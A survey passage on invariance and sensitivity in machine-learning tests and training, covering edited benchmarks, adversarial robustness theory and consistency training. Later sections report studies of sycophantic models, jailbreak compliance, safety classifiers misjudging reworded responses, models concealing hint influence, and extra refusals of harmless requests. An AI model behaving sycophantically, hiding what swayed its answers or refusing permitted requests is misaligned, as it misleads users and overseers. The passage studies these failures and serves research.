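The word classifier had learned, for example, that "horror" suggests a negative review. The workers kept this word when they rewrote negative reviews as positive, so it appears equally often with both labels in the combined data and is no longer a useful cue. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on both versions lowered the two classifiers' accuracy on original reviews by less than two points. It also raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%.

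The same mechanism can remove cues that a model should use. If workers always change "great" to "awful" but leave a sarcastic remark unchanged, the remark also appears with both labels. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this case mathematically and notes that it can easily arise when workers rely on a few simple editing patterns.

Kaushik and colleagues also show what happens when a model's input leaves out the edited sentence. In the entailment task described earlier, which has three possible labels, workers rewrote the first sentence of each pair twice, once for each of the other two labels. The researchers trained a small network on the second sentences alone, and it still labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. Because the second sentence stays the same, the network gives both edited pairs the label it gave the original.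 If that label was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both edited pairs, and if it was wrong for the original, it is right for one of them. The expected accuracy on the edited pairs is therefore 31% / 2 = 15.5%, and the measured accuracy was 15.4%.

### Searching for questions that should change the answer but don't

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for changes to a question's meaning that a model would miss. They used a version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, and the model can reply that there is no answer. One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. The model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. When the researchers changed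 the question to "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the probability of that answer rose to 99%.

Their program replaced names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. It counted an attack as successful if the model gave the same answer as before with a higher probability. With up to six replacements and 256 candidates at each step, replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions. Replacing other words succeeded on up to 95%.

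Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind. Of the questions with changed names, 84% were well formed and either needed a different answer or had none. Only 51% of the questions with other words changed were valid in this sense, since many were nonsense ("Who built the monks?") or still had the old answer. Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives 46% for names and about 48% for other words, so invalid edits account for nearly all of the apparent difference between the two methods. Both results are probably too low, because the program stopped at its first success and might have found a valid question if it had kept searching.

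These are worst-case rates, because the program could try thousands of versions of each question. They also include questions the model had already answered wrongly. The model's original answer was exactly right for only 56% of the questions where an attack succeeded.

Training on randomly altered questions with the label "no answer" cut the success rate with names from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall F1 score stayed at 76.5 because the score on questions with an answer fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model being more likely to output "no answer". But the training also raised the F1 score from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's passages with misleading added sentences, where the model has to find an answer.

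A language model can also write the edits, with people checking the results. In *FLUKE* (2025), by Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, GPT-4o made small changes such as turning "everyone loves dogs" into "no one loves dogs". For the classification tasks, annotators checked that each new text was fluent and contained the intended change. They then labelled the texts that passed, without knowing the original labels. The researchers dropped texts that failed the check or whose label was unclear. The models tested included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Negation was among the most damaging edits, and larger models were more robust only to superficial changes such as misspellings. The score penalises a model only when it gets exactly one of the original and edited texts right, so getting both wrong counts as robust.

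### Did the models miss "min", or recognise the problem?

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six 2025 models on 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job interviews. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 changed one word at a time in the problems, for example "max" to "min", up to ten times in a row. In another, the researchers deleted more and more of the text. The models wrote 11,853 programs in total. Only 54% of the programs reacted to a changed word, while 85% were still correct with 90% of the prompt missing.

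"Reacted" means that the program failed the tests for the original problem. Nobody wrote tests for the new problems, so the 54% includes programs that are wrong for both versions. The models failed 8–15% of the problems even before any edit, so a sizeable part of the 54% may have nothing to do with the changed word. Some models that didn't react may also have been right to keep their programs. Claude was asked for changes that would make the old solution fail, but nobody checked whether they did.

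The study's main example of a third kind of edit, replacing a common word with jargon, has this problem. The task is to count the segments of a text, defined as unbroken runs of non-space characters. The edits replaced "characters" with "scalars", then "glyphs" and "graphemes", and later "phonemes" and "morphemes". All the models kept splitting the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova count as a failure to adapt. But the spaces divide a text in the same places whether we call the things between them characters, glyphs or graphemes. Only "phonemes" and "morphemes", which refer to units of sound and meaning, make the task unclear.

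The two headline figures also come from only three of the six models, because the researchers tested the three reasoning models only with the function's name hidden. The 54% is an average over texts with up to ten changed words, not the rate for a single change. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models were even less sensitive than the others, but for changes like "max" to "min" the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

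The prompt normally includes the name of the function to write, which often describes the task. To test whether the models recognised known problems, the researchers replaced this name with a neutral word. The share of programs that reacted rose from 54% to 66%. When 90% of the text was deleted, the same replacement lowered the share that passed the original tests from 85% to 65%.

The 65% is good evidence of recall, because a programmer who had never seen these problems would be unlikely to solve about two thirds of them from a few scattered words and the input types. But the starting code may have revealed more than the input types, and more of the text may have remained than the reported 10%. In one place, the paper describes each step as deleting 10% of the *remaining* words. Ten such steps would leave about 35% of the text (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

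Tests that change the words give weaker evidence of recall. If a text asks for the minimum but the function is still called "findMax", the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name may be making a reasonable guess instead of remembering a solution. Names can also mislead models about code they only have to analyse. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 models relied too heavily on natural-language cues in code. A better test of recall would also change the name to "findMin", or use problems written after the models' training.

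### Is deleting words a sensitivity test?

A sensitivity test needs a change that gives the prompt a new correct answer, and deleting most of the prompt doesn't do that. If the remaining words still identify the task, the program that was correct for the full prompt is still correct. If they fit several tasks, the best response is probably to ask which one the user means, but Ismailov and Asanova required every model to return code. In that case, the original program is at least as good a guess as any other.

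Deletion isn't an invariance test either, because the shortened text no longer says everything the original did. The 85% therefore shows how little text the models needed, not how often they made a mistake. Welbl and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them, partly because they considered it unclear how a model should respond to unnatural text.

We can turn deletion into a sensitivity test by adding "not enough information" as a possible answer, much like the "no answer" option in SQuAD 2.0. People who don't know the original problem would read each shortened prompt and mark the point at which they can no longer identify the task. A model makes an error if it declines to answer before that point or still writes the original program after it.

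### New numbers and new methods in mathematics

The new answer is easier to know in mathematics problems, because it follows from the numbers by a fixed rule. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers tests equivariance, and it lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants, perhaps because the originals were in their training data, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

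Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much the scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5 Mini. But if a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points by chance. The variation alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's success depends on the particular numbers in a problem.

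A wrong answer after the numbers change can also come from an arithmetic slip in an otherwise correct solution. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, automatically sorted errors into calculation and reasoning errors, and found that models often failed at the arithmetic. Letting a model run code removes most calculation errors. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tests on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems whether this also makes accuracy more stable.

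New numbers usually leave the method of solution intact. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, also wrote edits that defeat it. Twelve doctoral students made two small changes to each of 279 hard competition problems. After one change the old method still works, and after the other it doesn't. The correct answer is new in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models:

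| Model | Original | New answer, same method | New answer, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, is a clear case of recall. It solved 32% of the original problems from the public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. When the problems were changed so that they had new answers but could be solved by the same method, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems.

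On MATH-Perturb, the two strongest models lost almost nothing when the solution method stayed the same, but 14 to 16 points when it changed. Researchers often take such results as evidence that models reproduce memorized solutions. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes another benchmark that alters key conditions, and its creators reached the same conclusion. But the new problems in MATH-Perturb are also harder by design, so a model could read them correctly and still lack the skill to solve them.

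Huang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by reading wrong solutions. In one problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit next to each other, which is 1/12. The edited version picks the three in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must then be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and about three of the ten wrong answers came from this mistake.

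The researchers examined 20 errors per model and estimate that recall of the old problem caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These estimates are rough, since o1-mini's 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 20% to 64%. They also found that adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt can make a model do worse on the problems that need a new method, so a familiar version can mislead a model even if the model has only just seen it.

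All of these models are old. Since o1-mini already had no trouble with new numbers, edits that make the original method fail are probably the more informative test for current models.

### False definitions of software terms

The most recent evidence comes from a test without calculations. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. For 2,678 of them, a program deleted a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". For the others, it replaced important words with related ones. The models then classified each definition as correct or incorrect.

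| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Accepted false definitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 12.5 |

On the false definitions alone, GPT-5.2 without reasoning looks best and Opus 4.6 looks worst. The differences in the last column reverse this order. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected nearly everything, so its verdict changed on at most 16.3 + 3.8 ≈ 20% of the pairs. It was excessively invariant because it gave the correct and the false version the same verdict at least 80% of the time, even though it rejected 96% of the false definitions.

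The prompt may partly explain the high rejection rates. The version that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the models didn't see the term, they had to guess what the text was supposed to define, and rejecting it was reasonable.

Some of the definitions labeled false are also hard to call false. One says that "conversational" describes a system in which the interaction resembles a human dialogue, but leaves out that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many readers would accept that definition. Opus accepted about 52% of the definitions with a deleted phrase but only 17% of those with replaced words, so debatable definitions like this one may account for many of its apparent errors.

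Ejaz and colleagues also read 50 of Opus's explanations for accepting a false definition. They judged that in 62% of these, the model had engaged with or noticed the flaw but accepted the definition anyway. One false definition describes demand paging as moving pages out of auxiliary storage when a program needs them, but no longer states where the pages go. Opus called it correct and supplied the missing destination, main memory, in its explanation. GPT-5.2 did much the same with a definition of standby redundancy, in which a spare part takes over after a failure. The false version doesn't specify what has to fail, but the model's explanation mentions the primary element.

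These explanations may not show how the models reached their verdicts, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. A model may also fill in a missing phrase without noticing that it is missing, as a proofreader who knows a text too well might. It would give the same verdict if it noticed the gap and decided that it didn't matter.

### Four reasons for missing a change

Suppose a well-known programming problem asks for the longest run of equal numbers in a list. A tester changes "longest" to "shortest", and the model still returns the longest run. The model may have missed the new word. It may have recognised the problem and reproduced a memorised solution. It may have treated "shortest" as a mistake and corrected it. Or it may have been unable to solve the new problem and solved the original instead.

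The wrong answer is a first clue to why the model failed, because the first three causes all lead to the old answer, while a model that lacks the skill will often produce an answer that is wrong for both versions. Testers should therefore record how many wrong answers match the old one. Ismailov and Asanova's tests identify the old answer but don't distinguish a correct new program from a broken one. An ordinary accuracy score makes that distinction but doesn't show whether a wrong answer is the old one.

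To separate the causes further, a tester can change one circumstance at a time:

| Possible causes | Control | Result that suggests the first cause | Result that suggests the second cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit not taken in, or recall | Make the same edit to a newly written problem | The model still misses it | The model now responds to it |
| Edit not taken in, or assumed mistake | Compare the instructions "read carefully" and "the wording is intentional" | Both help equally | The second helps more |
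| Edit not taken in, or missing skill | Put the changed word in capitals | The model solves the problem | The model still fails |
| Recall, or assumed mistake | Write a new problem with a function name that contradicts the text | The model follows the text | The model follows the name |
| Recall, or missing skill | Use an unfamiliar problem that needs the same new method | The model solves it | The model fails |
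| Assumed mistake, or missing skill | Say that the unusual wording is intentional | The model solves the problem | The model still fails |

The new problems have to be as difficult as the edited ones, or a difference in difficulty will look like recall. MATH-Perturb lacks this comparison, so its results can't reliably show how much of the best models' drop of 14 to 16 points comes from recall and how much from missing skill.

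The controls also need repeated runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited seating problem in half of its attempts. With only one attempt before a prompt change and one after, a useless change has a one in four chance of appearing to help.

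## When training for invariance removes sensitivity

Developers often train models to keep the same answer when the wording of an input changes. This can make a model less sensitive to meaning, because the training usually rewards the model only for keeping its answer, which it can do by ignoring changes that matter. The loss is not inevitable, since a model that is always correct would be both invariant to rewording and sensitive to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues explained how the loss occurs in image recognition.

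### Two opposite errors within the same distance

Developers typically protect a classifier from adversarial examples by training it to give the same label to every image within some distance ε of a training image. The distance can be, for example, the number of pixels that differ or the largest difference at any one pixel.

Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label O(x), so that f(x) = O(x), and let x* be another image within distance ε of x. The image x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label, f(x*) ≠ f(x). This definition assumes that x and x* have the same correct label. The image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if its correct label differs from that of x, O(x*) ≠ O(x), but the classifier gives both images the same label, f(x*) = f(x).

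Without the limit on distance, invariance-based examples would be trivial to find, because any ordinary 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8.

If every image within the distance has the same correct label as x, only the first of these errors can occur there, and the training works as its developers intended. The argument therefore depends on how well distance tracks the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O, which gives the correct label, if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. That is, if O(x) = O(x₁) but O(x) ≠ O(x₂), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

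The usual distances between images are not aligned. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by exactly as much as random noise that a viewer can't see.

### Why no radius works

In this example of a misaligned distance, the distance is the number of words replaced, and the original review, "The film was good", is positive. The last three columns of the table list the labels that the model is trained to give two other reviews, depending on the radius ε.

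| Review | Words replaced | Correct label | Radius 0 | Radius 1 or 2 | Radius 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was bad" | 1 | Negative | No demand | Positive | Positive |
| "This movie was great" | 3 | Positive | No demand | No demand | Positive |

With a radius of 0, the classifier may still mislabel "This movie was great", so it can be too sensitive. With a radius of 1 or 2, it may still make that mistake, and it must also label "The film was bad" as positive, so it is too invariant. With a radius of 3, it must label "This movie was great" correctly, but it must still label "The film was bad" as positive.

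If the radius is too small, the classifier may be excessively sensitive, though it may still label the distant review correctly. Any classifier that keeps its label constant within too large a radius will be excessively invariant, because some inputs within that radius have a different correct label. A developer could avoid these forced errors by choosing a separate radius for each input, just short of the nearest input with a different correct label, but finding that nearest input requires an oracle.

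### An aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Another option is to look for a better distance measure, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned one is as hard as building a classifier that is never wrong.

Suppose we have an aligned distance and one labelled example for each possible label. To classify a new input x, we find the example closest to x and copy its label. Exactly one of the examples has the same correct label as x. Because the distance is aligned, that example is closer to x than all the others, so the label we copy is always correct. For handwritten digits, ten labelled images, one per digit, would be enough to classify all other digit images correctly.

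Conversely, we can use a perfect classifier to define an aligned distance. We set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned because inputs with the same correct label are always closer than inputs with different ones.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At the time, it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained strongly robust classifiers.

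For each original image, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the original to look more like that image, either as little as possible or up to a fixed limit. The researchers measured the size of the change in two ways and generated 100 images for each. The first measure was the number of changed pixels. The second was the largest change to any pixel, where 0 is no change and 1 is a change from black to white, and for this measure they used limits of 0.3 and 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand.

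Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label. By this standard, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 images when it minimised the number of changed pixels, typically about 25 of 784. It succeeded on 21 images with a limit of 0.3 and on 37 with a limit of 0.4. The handmade changes with a limit of 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

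On the images whose digit had changed, robust classifiers agreed with people less often than an ordinary classifier did. With few changed pixels, the ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of the images, and five robust ones agreed on 27–58%. With the 0.4 limit, agreement was 51% for the ordinary classifier and 8–27% for the robust ones. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen images, but every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one under all three conditions.

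One classifier's developers had proved mathematically that, for 87% of the test images, the classifier would still give the original, correct label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had generated with this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

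The gap between 63% and 12% agreement mostly reflects how often the edits changed the digit. People saw a new digit in 37% of the generated images and 88% of the handmade ones, and the classifier disagreed with people at the same rates. The classifier kept the original label on 96 of the 100 generated images, so it recognised the new digit in at most four of the 37 that had one. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that no longer show the original digit.

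### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

A classifier that misses real changes in a digit can still do very well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, properties that predict the label in a dataset and change little even when the input changes a lot, but don't determine the correct answer. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Noise barely affects this number, but a person wouldn't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

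They analyse the idea in a toy task. Each input is a list of numbers that depends on a hidden value z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- x₁ is z/2, and the correct answer is its sign.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of the other d numbers is random, with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the correct answer 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the answer. But people who assemble datasets usually remove atypical cases, which can make irrelevant properties more predictive. The toy task represents this with a k close to 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the correct answer about 95.5% of the time.

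A classifier that looks only at the sign of x₂ therefore has an accuracy of about 95.5% on the cleaned data, ignoring a few labelling errors also added in the paper. It is also robust, because x₂ is always +1 or −1 and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. But changing x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, a change of only 0.6, reverses the correct answer and leaves the classifier's answer the same. If an opponent may change every number by up to 0.99, some change will always make this classifier wrong.

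The most accurate classifier for the cleaned data has the opposite fault. It gives each of the d faint clues a weight of roughly 1/√d. Shifting every clue by 1/√d changes its weighted total by about d × 1/√d × 1/√d = 1, and a small multiple of this shift can reverse its answer. With 10,000 clues, each has to move by only a few hundredths.

Developers can counteract an overly robust feature by randomising it during training, so that it no longer predicts the label. In the toy task, this means randomising everything except x₁, the number that determines the answer. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the digits by rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often than robust classifiers trained without this step, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

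### Is invariance to blame, or a wrong measure of similarity?

The forced errors occur because the training treats inputs with different correct answers as equivalent, so they don't show that invariance itself is harmful. If training required the same output only for inputs with the same correct answer, a perfect model would meet that requirement. Tramèr and colleagues also attribute the errors to the misaligned distance measure.

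Their lemma only partly answers this objection. It shows that it is hard to build a distance that ranks every pair correctly, but developers can start with pairs they are sure of. For example, renaming a local variable provably leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so training on such pairs doesn't force a model to mispredict any program's output.

However, a model can lose sensitivity even if nothing forces it to, because a reward for invariance alone doesn't favour a correct model over a constant one. In the digit experiments, classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2 per pixel were worse than the ordinary classifier at recognising new digits made with changes of 0.3 or more, yet their resistance to ordinary adversarial examples was only 6% at 0.3. Even training with limits below 0.1 made classifiers miss more new digits, although changes that small presumably seldom alter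 a digit. These results suggest that training on valid pairs can spread invariance to pairs where it is wrong.

Developers often can't avoid invalid pairs with text either. A chain of acceptable rewordings can lead from "superb" to "awful", and word embeddings can place opposites close together.

### Guarantees against word substitution

A ten-word review with five allowed versions of each word has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible wordings. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) cover all these wordings without trying each one. A program works layer by layer to the output, calculating the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any allowed substitutions.

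Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total is above 0. If the allowed versions of "good" score between 0.5 and 2, and all the other words together score between −0.3 and 0.4, the total is at least 0.2 for every combination, so the review is always labelled positive. The ranges calculated for a deep network are often much wider than the real ones, but developers can narrow them by training the network to reduce its worst possible error.

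Such a guarantee covers only edits that should leave the answer unchanged. The paper on symbol substitutions reports better results on adversarial examples and about the same accuracy on ordinary tests, but the digit classifiers show that ordinary accuracy can stay high while sensitivity falls.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested classifiers on harder language after this kind of training, using template sentences such as "It is false that this thriller is very good." Accuracy on negated reviews rose from 38% to 47–50% for one type of network, but accuracy on reviews that mix praise and criticism fell from 47% to 28–29% for another. Guessing would give 50%, so these small networks had little sensitivity to meaning even before the training.

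The ranges become too wide to be useful in a model as deep as BERT. SAFER, which does work with BERT, randomly replaces words with their neighbours in a word embedding during training. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) shows a case where SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose. The paper attributes the loss to chains of neighbours that connect many unrelated words. Its own method guarantees the right label for 76% of film reviews and 91% of Yelp reviews, but again only for edits that should not change the label.

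Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) ran the clearest test of the trade-off in text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They used SAFER to train BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then attacked the models in two ways. A synonym attack swaps words for others of similar meaning and succeeds if the model changes its answer, while an antonym attack swaps one word for its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

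SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. There was a similar trade-off when models had to recognise duplicate questions.

Some of the rise may be harmless, because an antonym doesn't always change the answer. The researchers point out that "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", even if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer here is right, but the test counts this as a successful attack. A more invariant model will keep its answer in such cases more often.

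### Consistency training

More recently, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, applies the same idea to chatbots. It aims to stop models from agreeing with users' wrong opinions (sycophancy) and from answering disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). In both cases, the model responds well to a plain prompt but badly when someone adds text that shouldn't matter.

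In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first writes a response y to the plain prompt. The developers then train it to write the same response to the prompt with the added text, by minimising

−log p(y | prompt with added text)

Activation consistency training instead makes the model's activations for the two prompts similar. The loss is the average squared distance between them, ‖h(prompt with added text) − h₀(plain prompt)‖², over the final stretch of text that the prompts share. h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. Neither method needs anyone to write example answers.

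The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The researchers trained separate versions against sycophancy (first two rows) and jailbreaks (last three).

| Measure | Before | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy without the user's opinion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Complied with disguised harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
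| Answered harmless lookalikes (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Answered harmless lookalikes (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are the closest thing to a sensitivity test here, because a model should answer them but refuse the requests they resemble. Training on responses nearly eliminated compliance with one set of jailbreaks, but the model also refused far more harmless requests. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the exact size of the increase in refusals is uncertain. The increase was smaller for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, which answered 97% of the WildJailbreak requests before training and 89% after, and 93% of the XSTest requests both times.

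The extra refusals may also be due to the choice of training examples, not just to invariance. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request, so every response it learned to copy was a refusal. A model can do well on such examples by refusing more often in general. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this.

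For sycophancy, the researchers measured accuracy on unmodified questions, but they did not test whether the model still responds when a user's remark should change the answer. For example, if a user asks for 2 + 2 and adds "Sorry, I meant 2 + 3", the model should answer 5. They warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much, and that their tests were not exhaustive.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made 108 faulty models and tested what seven kinds of consistency training did to them. To make sycophantic models, they trained on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it. The models then also confirmed wrong proposals, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. This is excessive invariance, because replacing a correct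 proposal with an incorrect one should change the model's verdict.

Consistency training reduced this fault in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, and made it worse in the others. It more often reduced some other faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task.

Part of their explanation concerns methods that generate several responses and train on the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to be faulty, choosing the highest-scoring one makes the fault more common. Suppose half of a model's responses are sycophantic and these always score higher than the others. The highest-scoring of three responses is then sycophantic if at least one of them is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. But Africa and Mani found that training a model on its own responses without selection accounted for much of the reduction in other faults, while selection and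 self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

Training a model to copy a whole response can also hide an influence without removing it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. After bias-augmented training, the models mentioned the hint less often when it had swayed them. They had learned to copy responses to prompts without the hint, and those responses never mention one.

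Imran and colleagues therefore train only on how often a model picks the hinted answer. Let p be this rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, and let T be 1 for a response that picks the hinted answer and 0 for any other. Each response earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

With p = 40% and p₀ = 5%, a response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that doesn't follow it gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as p and p₀ converge, and they don't depend on whether the response mentions the hint.

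On types of hint that the models had not seen in training, this method reduced the hints' influence on answers at least as well as copying responses did, and the models still mentioned the hints in their explanations about as often as before or more often. The study did not test how models respond to hints that contain relevant new information.

### Safety classifiers trained on paraphrases

Many chatbots rely on a separate classifier to check whether a response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that these classifiers can be very sensitive to wording. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

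They generated paraphrases of each response and trained six classifiers to give all the versions the same score. If p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n versions and p̂ is the target, the loss is the average distance from the target:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The choice of target mattered a lot. With the mean score as the target, the classifiers rarely changed their labels between paraphrases, but apparently because they rated nearly everything as safer. Some no longer gave any response in the test a confidently unsafe score. The classifiers' accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell by about one percentage point on average. Such a model, which Pinneri and Louizos call "robust in a trivial sense", is approaching a constant model.

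They got better results by choosing a target near the main cluster of scores, and leaning towards "unsafe" when the scores were evenly spread. Before this training, the larger version of LLaMA Guard changed its label on at least one paraphrase for 45% of the responses, averaged over three confidence levels. Training reduced this to 25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five of the six classifiers and barely changed for the sixth.

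The rise in accuracy is only indirect evidence against a general loss of sensitivity, because BeaverTails doesn't pair safe responses with slightly edited versions that are unsafe, and the study's other measures compare only paraphrases. A classifier could improve on typical responses and still become worse at detecting an added "not".

This is worth checking because some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning, and training on such pairs teaches a classifier to ignore real differences. A small language model both wrote and filtered the paraphrases. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were very similar in meaning. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but it then accepted only 24 pairs and missed over 90% of the very similar ones. One of the published paraphrases turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent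 any unauthorized access", which would let in people who have permission.

### Training on both kinds of pair

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models on invariance tests with the loss −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of label k before and after the edit. This loss is zero whenever the model gives both versions the same label with probability 1, even if the label is wrong. After training on invariance and directional tests alone, BERT labelled 95% of a set of film reviews as negative, although only 47% were negative.

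The natural remedy is to add pairs whose answers should differ. In reading comprehension, for example, training on altered questions with the label "no answer" made a model less likely to miss a change. Chen and colleagues combine both kinds of pair in one loss:

L = −log f(y | x) + α d(x, xₛ) + β max(0, m − d(x, xₐ))

The first term rewards the correct label y for the original text x. The text xₛ is x with words replaced by synonyms, xₐ is x with a word replaced by an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, from 0 to 1. The second term reduces the distance between x and xₛ, and the third increases the distance between x and xₐ until it is at least m. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

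The researchers got the best results with m = 1. If α and β are also 1, and the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, then the last two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Moving the antonym version to 0.8 lowers the sum to 0.4. A model that represents every text identically would get the full penalty of 1 for the antonym version.

They also tried a triplet loss, which requires the synonym version to be closer than the antonym version by some margin. The table gives the results for BERT in percent. A2T is an older method that trains on synonym attacks but provides no guarantee.

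| Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Both kinds of pair, loss above | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
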